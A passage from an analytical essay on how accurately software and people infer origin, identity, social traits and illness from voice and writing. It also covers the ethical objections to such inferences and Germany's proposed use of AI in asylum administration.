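Medicine is a harder case for the critics. A doctor who notices on the phone that a patient's speech has become slurred may recognise a stroke in time to treat it, and calling this a wrong would be absurd. The critics can reply that the patient called for medical advice and the doctor uses the guess to help. If an insurer noticed the same slurring during a call about a claim and raised the premium, an equally correct guess would leave the patient worse off. Mühlhoff wants a public debate to produce a list of permitted purposes for such data and models, and suggests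 including health research.

Stark and Hutson make no such exception. They dismiss assistive uses as a repeat of the phrenologists' good intentions, and their definition seems broad enough to cover a clinic's voice test for disability. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a patient who asks for a voice test and gets the result in confidence has chosen to share the information, can discuss it with the doctor, and has no reason to keep quiet.

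To build such a test, researchers need recordings of many patients, who can consent only for themselves, but the finished program also works on people who never agreed to anything, such as the teacher. Mühlhoff therefore wants limits on permitted uses to apply to trained models as well as to the original data, and argues that individual consent should not be enough to permit training models that affect other people.

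A rule against inference could also stop software from understanding speech. Software can't transcribe Hindi-accented English well without adjusting to the accent. Stark and Hutson foresee the complaint that their definition covers harmless tools. They accept it, and answer that many common technologies rely on the same principles as physiognomy. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal to regulate the conclusions that software produces is a better answer. Applied to speech, it would let a dictation program use an accent to get the words right, and require a justification only if the program reported where the speaker came from.

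That works for a program with one function, but an audio language model will transcribe a recording or guess the speaker's origin, depending on what the user asks. Its maker cannot justify every purpose in advance, and may not know the user's purpose. A rule would have to place much of the duty on the user, or require the maker to train the model to refuse some questions.

### When the software improves

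Suppose an employer screens the voices of 10,000 job applicants for Parkinson's disease, which 100 of them have, and then replaces the screening program with a much more accurate one.

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Ill people flagged | 60 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5.7% | 50% |

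Anyone who objects to the screening because it is unreliable should welcome the new program, which wrongly flags 891 fewer healthy people. If it became perfect, they would have no objection left. Those who object to the exposure of ill people have more to worry about than before, because the new program finds 39 more of them and its flags are much more likely to be correct. Under the old program, an ill applicant could plausibly say that the software was wrong, as it was for 94% of the people it flagged. Better accuracy makes that denial implausible and the software more attractive to other employers.

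Greater accuracy makes only some of these wrongs worse. The number of people flagged falls from 1,050 to 198, so fewer people face unequal treatment, which Mühlhoff condemns whether or not the prediction is right. An applicant who never hears about the flag cannot contest it, however accurate the software is. The loss of control does get worse, and so does the pressure to stay silent if people learn how good the software has become.

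Critics who doubt the program's reliability want published error rates and independent tests on the right population. Those who object to the inference itself want limits on who may run the program and for what purpose, even if it passes those tests.

The second group would disagree about DIAS. An asylum office has a legitimate reason to ask where applicants come from, and the applicants have already named a country. DIAS could therefore meet Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand for relevance, and whether they approved of it might then depend largely on its accuracy. Stark and Hutson would presumably reject it even if it were accurate, because it infers people's origins from their voices. Mühlhoff's answer would depend on whether a public debate put asylum screening on the list of permitted purposes.

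Campaigners can argue both that a voice test makes mistakes and that using it wrongs people even when its guess is correct. If they object only to the mistakes, their objection would no longer apply if the test's maker fixed them.

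## Whether machines read voice and writing better than people

How urgent these objections are depends partly on how software compares in accuracy, cost and reach with the people who would otherwise do the guessing. The result varies by task, and much of the evidence comes from testing people and software on different recordings or texts.

### A writer's first language

People who write in a foreign language leave traces of their first language. A Spanish speaker may write "I have twenty years" because Spanish uses the verb "have" for age. *Native language identification* is the inference of someone's first language from such traces. Researchers often test it on TOEFL11, a collection of English exam essays whose writers each had one of eleven first languages, so random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

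Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 these essays without training it on labelled examples. It identified the writer's native language correctly 91.7% of the time, a record for the collection. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024) reports 95.5% on a second collection, written by highly proficient learners of English. GPT-4 also did well without a list of languages to choose from, which matters because someone snooping on a writer seldom has one.

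There is much less evidence on how well people do. In a 2015 pilot study, Shervin Malmasi and colleagues asked people to sort essays by the writer's first language, with only five languages to choose from. The participants did no better than the software of the time. GPT-4 has since beaten that older software, so it is probably more accurate than most people too, though this comparison is indirect. Someone who has taught English in Seoul for twenty years might match GPT-4 on essays by Koreans while knowing little about the mistakes that Turks make.

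GPT-4's scores may also be too high. Five language models with openly available weights, used without extra training, got between 13.6% and 75.8% right. The 2024 paper raises the concern that GPT-4 and similar models had seen the essays during training, perhaps with the answers. GPT-4 may instead have been a much better model, and testing it on essays written after its training would show which explanation is right. The model may also rely on something other than style, since an essay may mention the writer's country. Zhang and Salle report that its explanations cited spelling errors, sentence patterns and phrases translated word for word, but such explanations are unreliable.

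Machines are cheaper than people at this task, because reading an essay costs a model almost nothing. But the collection doesn't show that they can identify anybody's first language, because every essay in it comes from a learner with one of eleven first languages. Suppose a model recognises 92% of Korean writers and wrongly labels 1% of everybody else as Korean. On a forum where one poster in 100 is Korean, slightly less than half of the people it labels Korean would be Korean.

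### Whether two recordings are of the same person

Deciding whether two recordings of unfamiliar voices are of the same person is much harder than recognising a friend on the phone, yet courts often leave it to a judge or jury. In 2013 a US federal court refused to admit expert evidence on a voice because it considered the jury "perfectly well-equipped" to make the comparison.

In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) compared 169 untrained listeners with a forensic program that works from voiceprints. The listeners and the program judged the same 61 pairs of recordings of Australian men, each about 15 seconds long. To match a real case, one recording in each pair sounded like a phone call with people talking in the background, and the other like an interview in an echoing room. The listeners answered with likelihood ratios in favour of one speaker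 or two.

The program was right 87% of the time, and every listener did worse. On the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where 0 is perfect and 1 means no information, the program scored 0.42 and the best listener 0.51. More than half of the English-speaking listeners and three-quarters of the Spanish-speaking listeners scored 1 or higher, so a court would have been better off without their judgments. Most of the Australian listeners had overestimated how well they would do.

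A listener can do better than chance and still score above 1. One listener entered 100 for nearly every pair, sometimes in favour of one speaker and sometimes of two, and scored 2.29. Another always entered 2 and scored 0.93. The formula implies that both were right about two-thirds of the time, so the difference came almost entirely from overconfidence. The program had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted its ratios to these recording conditions, while the listeners had no such help. Basu and colleagues reply that judges get no help either. Their reply is good for deciding whom a court should trust, but weaker for judging what people can learn to hear.

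Juries discuss the evidence, which might improve their judgement. Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024), in a later paper of the same title, had 23 groups of Australians listen together and agree on an answer for each of 12 pairs. The groups did much better than their members had done alone, and 5 of the 23 beat the program. The researchers had picked the pairs to cover the program's whole range of results, so pairs it had got wrong were overrepresented. Its cost was 0.60 on these pairs and would have been about 0.41 on a typical dozen. This suggests that fewer groups would have beaten it on typical pairs, though the groups might also have found those easier.

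Basu and colleagues cite two studies, using test recordings from around 2010, in which trained forensic practitioners made as few errors as a program, or fewer. Untrained listeners have also beaten programs on very short clips. But the programs in these studies were older, and each generation since has been much better. In another study they cite, ten listeners could see a program's score before they answered. Only one was more accurate than the program alone, which suggests that a human check may not correct the program's errors.

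Programs are more accurate than untrained people on unfamiliar voices, but it is unclear whether they are now more accurate than experts. They are still poor at picking a stranger out of a crowd from a short, noisy clip. The highest ratio this program gave in favour of a match was about 750. If the police had 10,000 equally likely suspects, that ratio would raise the probability that a particular man was the speaker from 0.01% to about 7%.

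### Where a speaker grew up

Dialect recognition scores are hard to compare because they depend on how many answers are possible and how similar the dialects are. DIAS identifies the correct group of Arabic dialects out of five about 85% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In Gombe's study, untrained Nigerians recognised their own accent in English 71% to 81% of the time. The lower figure for people doesn't show that they are worse, because they judged different accents in a different language and answered a different question.

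The German figure could not show that the software beats experts, because experts had labelled the test recordings. If an expert mislabelled a recording and the software got it right, the software's answer was counted as wrong. Wilson's experiment had a reliable answer for each voice, but no program to compare with the professional analysts.

General-purpose models have a harder task than DIAS because they were not trained specifically on the dialects in question. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang and colleagues asked four older audio language models to name English speakers' accents. The best got 41% right, well above the 5% expected from random guessing but still poor for an official who needs an answer. The models' answers were also unstable. One model correctly called a speaker Scottish, but when the researchers asked it to give its reasoning as well, it called him American.

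DIAS is cheaper than a human report, and BAMF has used it on a large scale, but neither fact shows that it is as accurate as human analysts.

### What audio language models can tell from a voice

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published HearSay, a much broader test with 22,064 clips, many of them from public lectures. The researchers took facts about the lecturers from official biographies and public records, using only what was stated outright. Clips of people whose age, weight or health was on record came from other collections. The researchers told 13 models to act as a "forensic vocal profiler", ignore the words, and infer one of eight attributes from the sound. Another model marked the answers and counted every refusal as wrong.

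| Attribute | Random guessing | Average accuracy of nine open models | Highest accuracy of any model | Refusals by open models | Refusals by four closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 16.6% |
| Age | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Accent | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 0.1% | 17.8% |
| Education | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% | 5.3% | 28.8% |
| Income | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% | 20.1% | 51.1% |
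| Social class | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.9% |
| Weight | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% | 11.5% | 36.4% |
| Health | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Gender is the only trait that most models identify easily, and most people identify it easily too. On age and accent, the average open model did somewhat better than guessing. On the other traits it did no better than guessing, or worse, although a few models did noticeably better. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best scores for education and income.

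Because refusals count as errors, the table understates what some models can do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35% of the income questions right and refused 46%, so it was right about 64% of the time when it answered, the best result of all. Excluding refusals gives an implausible result for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, which refused 63% of the questions about gender and had only 12% of its remaining answers marked correct. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so many of these answers were probably evasions that the marking model did not count as refusals.

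The instructions did not list the possible answers, so a model could be marked wrong for describing a speaker in words that matched no category. That may be why so many averages are below random guessing. The marking could also be generous. Wang and colleagues present the answer "50–60 years old" as a success twice, once for a "senior adult" and once for someone in the next category up, "the elderly".

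To check whether the models were using the recordings, the researchers also asked the questions with silent audio. The weaker models' answers hardly changed, particularly on income, yet one of these models, MERaLiON, had the second-highest income score in the test, 51.7%. A model that makes little use of the recording can score that well if its most common answer is right for about half of the speakers, or if the marking is lenient. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for income, and the best model's score of 61.2% is weaker evidence that it can infer income from voice than it first appears.

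The researchers' other check, replacing the recordings with transcripts, can't show anything about health. The clips were of coughs, laughs, sighs and throat-clearing, so their transcripts contain almost no words. The recordings are also a poor test of whether a model could detect an illness from ordinary speech.

HearSay had no human listeners, so it doesn't show whether people's strong opinions about who sounds rich or educated are more or less accurate than the models' answers. The models may also have had an advantage over ordinary listeners, because the lectures were public videos and some could have been in their training data.

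### Where people do better

People outperformed machines most clearly in *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests whether voice assistants respond sensibly to what they hear, for example by not explaining a power drill to a child. To find out whether bad responses came from mishearing, the researchers also asked eight audio models direct questions about the speakers and compared their answers with those of three people.

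| What they had to judge | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Child, middle-aged or older speaker | 95.0% | 76.0% |
| Native or non-native accent | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Slurred or sober speech | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Angry or neutral speech | 91.2% | 64.3% |

Random guessing would get 33% of the ages and 50% of the accents right. Gemini 3 Pro did best on both, and most of the other models did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, for instance, got 58.5% of the ages right.

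This is strong evidence that these models missed things that are obvious to people, but the test favoured the people. Most of the speech was synthetic, and the researchers made it from reference voices with traits that people could clearly hear. They also checked a sample with human listeners and remade 23 clips, mostly because listeners disagreed about the emotion. The correct answer was how a voice was meant to sound, so the test was unlikely to include many cases like a real speaker of 50 who sounds 35, whose age many people would get wrong.

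The human scores also come from very few people. The original three listeners got 95% of the ages right, and in a separate listening test, two people from outside the research team got 91.7% right. The best model still scored well below both groups. The accent question was also very easy. Telling a native speaker from a foreigner is far simpler than telling a Syrian from an Iraqi, so success on this question is little evidence of how well people or machines can judge origin.

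Wang and colleagues also asked their eight models about education, income, social class, weight and health, using clips from HearSay. This time they left refusals out of the accuracy scores. Gemini 3 Pro was right about education and weight 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and about income 46% of the time, compared with 33%. It did worse than guessing on social class and health. GPT-4o-Audio refused 45% of all the questions and Kimi-Audio refused 17%, while none of the other models refused more than 5%.

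The two sets of results don't agree well. Kimi-Audio got social class right 30% of the time in the original HearSay test and 51% in VoxSafeBench. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on income than its predecessor had on the questions it answered. Different clips, questions or marking rules could explain such gaps. If those differences can move a score by 20 points, the score is a poor basis for judging whether machines beat people.

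These results also don't show what the newest models can do, because VoxSafeBench tested nothing newer than the Gemini 3 generation and HearSay tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5. Author recognition improved greatly between two models released less than two months apart. Models may not improve as fast at reading voices, but a lead of 8 points on accent could disappear quickly.

### Which tasks suit machines

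Machines do best at comparing a sample with more examples than a person could remember. Hardly anyone knows the typical mistakes of learners from eleven language backgrounds, or has compared the voices of thousands of strangers. Machines probably have the same advantage in recognising authors, since a reader can know the styles of some colleagues but not of everyone who reviews for a large conference. People do best at noticing whether a speaker seems, for example, young, drunk or angry, which they practise in every conversation.

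This division is plausible, but the choice of test material may explain part of it. The forensic program had been adjusted to the kind of recording in the test, while the synthetic voices had to be clear to human listeners. There is not yet a fair comparison of machines and people for income, education, social class or weight, or for the dialect distinctions that matter in asylum cases.

A proper comparison of machines and people would need new recordings that no model could have been trained on. Several hundred volunteers, including some who had moved between regions, could document where they had lived, what they had studied and what they earned, and then read a set text and talk freely. The set text would show what can be learned from the voice alone, and the free speech would show how much the words add. Models and human listeners would get the same clips over an ordinary phone line and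 choose from the same list of answers, with "don't know" counted separately.

The choice of people to compare a machine with matters just as much. Untrained listeners are the right comparison for a jury, but an asylum office could hire a linguist working with a native speaker, so a fair test of its software would include such teams. The people and the machine should get the same practice examples with answers, and both should state how confident they are, so that the test can penalize overconfidence equally in both. The test should also include a model given only silent audio, to show what score is possible by always giving the most common answer.

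The contest would also need many clips. With only 12, one lucky guess raises a score by about 8 percentage points. With about 350, a gap between 90% and 85% would be twice its standard error, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need that many clips for each attribute and would have to repeat the test as new models came out. They would also have to keep the recordings private, because later models might otherwise train on them.

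## Whether health can be read from the voice outside the laboratory

Software analyzes voices best when trained on many examples, but recordings of people with a confirmed illness are scarce. Five collections that researchers widely use to study speech disorders and depression have between 15 and 275 speakers each. A program trained on so few people, often recorded in a single room, may not work on anyone else.

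### Why illness changes speech

To speak, a person pushes air past the vocal folds and shapes the sound with the tongue, lips and jaw while choosing the next words. Parkinson's disease stiffens and slows the muscles, which makes speech quieter, flatter in pitch and less distinct. According to *Multi-Channel Spectro-Temporal Representations for Speech-Based Parkinson's Disease Detection*, up to 90% of patients have speech problems at some stage, sometimes before other symptoms become obvious. People with depression tend to speak more slowly, with more hesitation and longer pauses. People with Alzheimer's disease struggle to find words and lose track of what they are saying. None of these signs is unique to one illness, and a cold, a sedative or a bad night's sleep can also make a voice slow or flat.

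To build a detector, researchers record people with and without a diagnosis, often doing the same task, such as reading a sentence or describing a picture. They then train a classifier to find the combinations of pitch, loudness and timing, or the neural-network vectors, that best separate the two groups. The classifier is specialised, unlike the general-purpose models that did no better than guessing about health in the HearSay test. But it will use any difference between the two sets of recordings, even one the illness didn't cause.

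### COVID-19 and the people who volunteered

During the pandemic, many teams reported that software could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a few spoken words. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 such papers, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then ran a much larger test as part of the British government's pandemic response.

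The researchers invited volunteers from two sources between March 2021 and March 2022. NHS Test and Trace offered the public swab tests, which the vast majority took because they had symptoms. REACT, a survey of how common the coronavirus was, tested random samples of people from the NHS patient register whether or not they felt ill. Volunteers used their own phones or computers to record themselves reading a sentence about cream tea, breathing out sharply and coughing. The researchers linked the recordings to laboratory test results for 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 were infected.

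Because of this recruitment, a program could guess who was infected without detecting anything specific to the virus. Most infected volunteers had taken a test because they felt ill, while the survey supplied many uninfected people who felt well. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers, but 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A program could therefore do well by picking out anyone who sounded hoarse or congested, including people with a cold. It could also use anything else that differed between the two sources, such as the speakers' ages.

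Coppock and colleagues measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. A classifier gives each recording a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Unlike precision, the AUC does not depend on how common the illness is.

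When the researchers split the volunteers into training and test groups at random, as earlier studies had done, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846, meaning it ranked the infected person higher in about 85 of 100 pairs of infected and uninfected people. They then built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched on symptoms, age, sex and recruitment route, so the classifier could not use those traits to tell the two groups apart. The AUC fell to 0.619, or about 62 of 100 pairs.

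The classifier may have learned to detect symptoms and missed a subtler sound of the virus. The researchers tested this by retraining it on matched groups, where symptoms were no help, but the AUC rose only to 0.635. Even that performance may have little to do with COVID-19. In an exploratory check, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. This should have left nothing to detect, but a simpler classifier still scored 0.55, compared with 0.60 before the swap. The groups may have differed in something the researchers had not measured, such as background sound.

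The matched score understates what a recording reveals, because matching removes differences in symptoms, which are a real sign of infection. In a test group with a more typical mix of ages and symptoms, the AUC from recordings alone was 0.733. A program that used only people's answers about their symptoms and background scored 0.757, and one that used both the answers and the recordings scored 0.787. A clinic that can hand out a questionnaire therefore gains little from the recording. An employer who has only a recording would gain more from it, but would mostly learn that the person sounds ill.

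### Detectors that work on silence

A recording also carries traces of the room and the microphone. In the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, people with and without the disease describe the same picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a program on these recordings, and it was right 97.2% of the time. When they gave it only the silent gaps, it was right 98.9% of the time. Another version, trained on the participants' speech, could tell 83.1% of the time whether a participant was ill from the *interviewer's* voice. The researchers blame background noise and other recording conditions, which evidently differed between the two groups. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious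 movements.)

After the researchers filtered out steady noise and evened out the volume, the program was right 82% of the time on full recordings and 63.1% on silence. With Mandarin recordings of patients from a Shanghai hospital, it scored 81% on full recordings and 57.3% on silence, which is roughly chance. So speech seems to carry signs of Alzheimer's disease, and about 80% is a much better estimate of accuracy than 97%. But these people had already been diagnosed and were doing a set task, and milder cases in ordinary conversation would probably be harder to detect.

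In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections. In TORGO, the collection of slurred speech, silence gave better results than full recordings with all three sets of measures they tried. The test group had only about three speakers, so the exact scores mean little. However, the program relied heavily on loudness, which depends partly on how close someone sits to the microphone.

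Their result for depression is harder to interpret. On DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews, the programs did about as well with silence as with speech, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.60 and 0.75. A program that called everybody healthy would get about 0.66, so these programs may have detected very little from either. On the two Parkinson's collections, the programs mostly did better with speech than with silence. After noise removal, scores on a Spanish collection were 0.68 to 0.74 for full recordings and 0.48 to 0.62 for silence, which suggests that the voice itself carried some signs of the disease.

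A program can also score well by recognising people it heard in training. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut 189 of the DAIC-WOZ interviews into short segments. One program was right 97.65% of the time when its training data included other segments from the people in the test, but only 58.74% of the time when the researchers replaced those segments with the same amount of speech from other people. Each participant had a single label, depressed or not, so a program that recognised the voice could repeat the label. The best of the twelve versions the researchers tried got 70.31% right on new speakers, while labelling everyone as not depressed would be right for about 70% of the participants.

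Small collections make such shortcuts harder to notice. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) reports that among 59 Alzheimer's detectors, those with more data tended to have lower accuracy. More data should help a program learn, so many of the high scores from small collections probably came from shortcuts or luck.

### Parkinson's disease at home and on the phone

There is better evidence that Parkinson's disease affects the voice early. The review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* describes WATCH-PD, a multi-centre study using phones and smartwatches. The voices of people with early, untreated Parkinson's differed from those of healthy people of the same age, and the change in pitch was measurable even when clinicians rated their speech as normal. The researchers found no further change over a year. These are differences between group averages,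 so they do not show that software can pick out individual patients.

Islam, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings*, tested PARK, a program that asks people to smile, tap finger and thumb together and read a sentence in front of a webcam. They used data from 1,865 people in eight studies and kept two groups entirely for testing. One group did the tasks at a wellness centre in Ohio, where staff could help, and the other did them at home across the United States. In these two groups and a third test set, sensitivity was 83% to 87%, specificity 71% to 78% and the AUC 0.85 to 0.87.

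This is a good result for software on ordinary webcams, and it held among people new to the program. But the home test covered only 67 sessions, so its sensitivity is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. In both outside groups, the people without Parkinson's had no known movement disorder, so the tests don't show whether PARK can tell Parkinson's from other conditions that cause shaking or slurred speech. The scores also combine data from the voice, face and hand. A phone company would have only the voice, and would probably do worse.

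Šubert, Illner and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls*, came closer to what a phone company could do. They gave 74 volunteers in the Czech Republic phones that recorded their side of everyday calls for up to two years, which produced 33,029 usable calls. Software transcribed the calls, and language models used only the words to measure, for example, how closely each sentence followed from the last and how predictable the wording was.

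Of the volunteers, 21 had a sleep disorder that makes people act out their dreams and often precedes Parkinson's disease or a form of dementia. Over the two years, their speech became less coherent and less varied compared with that of healthy volunteers. Using calls from the first three months, the program separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79, according to the paper's results section, though its abstract gives 0.82. Twenty-one calls per person were enough for stable measurements.

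The program could hardly distinguish people who already had Parkinson's from healthy volunteers, with an AUC of 0.58. The researchers point out that the Parkinson's group was about ten years younger and was taking medication, which may have improved their language. This explanation is plausible, but a sign that is clearer before the disease than during it needs confirming in a larger group. All the volunteers came from one centre, and all but three were men.

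Because the method needs only words, someone could also try it on emails or messages. It might not work there, since writers can revise, and typed text has fewer false starts and unfinished sentences than a phone call. Even transcripts of speech have given mixed results. Jouaiti and Ma cite several studies that detected depression from transcripts, but the text-based programs in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) did poorly, perhaps because of how the researchers divided up the speech.

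### Depression and the cost of a false alarm

The largest of these tests of a depression detector evaluated Kintsugi Voice, a commercial product. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants spent at least 25 seconds answering "How was your day?" on their own devices and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on depression symptoms. The tool was trained on data from 10,442 of them, then tested on predicting which of the other 4,456 had scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for moderate depression. Its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%.

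The study avoided several of the earlier problems by using thousands of people and many different microphones, and by testing the tool on people who were not in the training data. A primary-care journal published it, but the researchers did not test the tool on patients in a clinic. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and had shares in it. The published accuracy leaves out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, whose results the tool classed as uncertain. If the same proportion of them were above the cut-off as in the rest of the group, the tool flagged only about 57% of all the people above it.

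The Annals of Family Medicine (2025), which published the study, included *spectrum bias* in its discussion questions for readers. This bias arises when researchers evaluate a test on people who differ from those doctors will use it on, for example because they include more severe cases. Just over 45% of the study's participants were above the cut-off, a far higher share than in the general population.

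The tool's errors also differed by sex. It missed 41% of the men and 26% of the women above the cut-off, and wrongly flagged 16% of the men and 31% of the women below it. Mazur and colleagues suggest that such a program may wrongly associate a masculine voice with a lower risk of depression, because depression is less common in men. If so, its apparent ability to detect depression comes partly from detecting the speaker's sex.

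Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom would score above the cut-off. The formula for precision gives:

**(0.713 × 0.10) ÷ [(0.713 × 0.10) + (0.265 × 0.90)] = 0.0713 ÷ 0.3098 = 23%**

The tool flags 310 patients, and 239 of them are below the cut-off. In the study, 69% of the flags were right, mainly because so many participants were depressed.

In a clinic, it may be good enough that 23% of the patients the tool flags have depression. A nurse can give the 310 flagged patients the nine-question form, which by definition clears the 239 who were flagged wrongly. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 4% of American primary-care visits include any screening for depression, so a tool that took no staff time could find people whom doctors now miss. The clinic could instead give the form to all 1,000 patients, which would take more time but would also find the 29 people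 whom the tool missed.

An employer who used the tool to reject job applicants would turn away the same 239 people, with no form to clear them, and women would get more of the false alarms. The employer would also reject the 71 people the tool flagged correctly.

Coppock and colleagues give a formula for weighing such outcomes, which assigns a value to each kind of right and wrong answer. In a simple version, let *B* be the benefit of flagging someone who is depressed and *C* the cost of flagging someone who is not, and count everything else as zero. The average value of screening one person is then:

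**0.0713 × B − 0.2385 × C**

Screening does more good than harm if the benefit of a correct flag (*B*) is more than about 3.3 times the harm of a false one (*C*). In a clinic, *C* is a few minutes spent on a form and *B* may be treatment for a serious illness, so screening easily meets this threshold. For job applicants, *C* is a lost job, and a correct flag harms them too, so *B* is negative and screening does more harm than good at any level of accuracy.

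The same organisation may be able to use a detector in both ways. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) studied a model that analyses words and sound, aiming to improve how depression is detected and treated. The study took place at Highmark Health, an American company that both insures people and provides care. An insurer with such a score could also use it to decide whom to cover, and the score would be no more accurate for that purpose.

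### What became of the companies

Kintsugi closed in early 2026. It had been seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of medical device. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says that Kintsugi spent four years and $16 million on this without filing its application. However, Kintsugi's slides for the FDA mention a submission. They also describe a further study that compared the tool with clinicians' interviews, a much better standard than a form that people fill in themselves.

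In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the founder, Grace Chang, blames timing, luck and a "distressed market", and announces that the company is releasing its technology to the public. Researchers can now test it independently, but employers can also download it, and regulators that oversee the sale of medical devices will find it harder to control a free program.

Another company, Clarigent Health, made an app that more than 80 schools in Cincinnati used to assess pupils' suicide risk based on counselling sessions. The company appears to have closed in early 2025, two months after the Cincinnati Enquirer investigated it, according to the newspaper's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*.

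These closures are weak evidence about accuracy, since companies with good products also fail. Other companies still sell voice analysis. In *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch* (2026), Henry O'Connell, chief executive of Canary Speech, predicts that the technology will spread to safety monitoring in hospital wards.

### What a detector should have to show

Before anyone relies on a health detector, its makers should stop adjusting it and test it on new people, at new sites and with new microphones. The healthy group should match the patients in age, sex, education and method of recruitment. The test should also include people with other illnesses that affect speech, because doctors usually have to distinguish one illness from another. The makers should run the detector on the silent parts of the recordings, where it ought to fail, and compare it with a cheap alternative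 such as a questionnaire.

People who plan to use the program in several languages should repeat the test in each one. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) notes that depression detectors often fail to carry over between very different languages, such as English and Chinese, which uses pitch to distinguish words. Changing one thing at a time helps testers find out why a detector does worse. In the multiple sclerosis study, a depression detector did worse on people who had that disease, spoke another language and had made their recordings under different conditions, so the researchers could not tell which difference caused the drop.

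None of the three most realistic tests meets all these conditions:

| Condition | Kintsugi Voice (depression) | PARK (Parkinson's) | Czech phone calls (early signs of Parkinson's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Varied microphones | Yes | Yes, in the home test | No, one model of phone |
| New sites | No, same online recruitment | Partly | No, one centre |
| Matched healthy group | No | No | Age and sex only |
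| More than one language | No | No | No |

PARK is rated only "partly" for new sites because the Ohio centre also supplied some of its training recordings, though from different people. Its home test is the stronger of the two, and repeating it with several hundred people, including some with other movement disorders, would show much more clearly whether the program detects Parkinson's itself. For depression, *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to analyse patients' speech during medical interviews and follow them over time. According to the protocol, existing research has too little long-term data and too few patients who speak languages other than English.

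## How governments and companies use such inferences

Many organisations act on guesses from voice and writing without publishing tests like these. Others have only run a trial, filed a patent or proposed a law, and some deny their critics' accusations.

### Germany's migration bill

BAMF already uses DIAS, but the government's plans to use more AI in migration offices are still before parliament. Deutschlandfunk's *Behörden sollen KI bei Asylanträgen nutzen dürfen* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 29 July. The Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on 23 November, and the Bundestag was still discussing the bill three days later, according to *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026).

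The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would allow the authorities to:

- train AI systems on the personal data in their files, or use those data to adapt systems made by outside companies;
- analyse closed cases for patterns in how officials decided them;
- compare what an applicant says with public information on the internet.

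The government wants to be able to keep real names in the training data. It explains in its notes on the bill that names can reveal regional or social origin and religion. BAMF already uses software to infer origin from names.

The analysis of closed cases could look at whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region, or whether officials refuse people with certain characteristics unusually often. The bill forbids using the findings for profiling, but the government also writes that they should influence how closely officials examine future applications. If officials look harder at applicants from a particular town because earlier applications from there often failed, an honest applicant from that town will hardly notice the difference from profiling.

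The internet search has tighter limits. BAMF could use it only in individual cases, when it has concrete reasons to doubt a statement that matters to the decision and needs the search to settle the doubt. It could read anything open to the public, including pages that require registration or payment, but not private messages. The bill excludes biometric data, and an official must assess every result. The government describes a simple search that starts from known facts, which would seem to rule out using writing style to find an applicant's anonymous accounts.

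The government's examples of reasons for doubt include a dialect that does not fit the region the applicant claims to come from, so a contradictory DIAS result could presumably lead to a search. If only 5% of claims are false, as in the earlier example, most of these searches would be of honest people. Some of them would benefit, since an old post about school in Aleppo might remove the doubt. But MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports computer scientist Alexander Steen's warning that the queries themselves could pass sensitive information to third parties. That would be particularly dangerous for someone whose persecutors don't know where they are.

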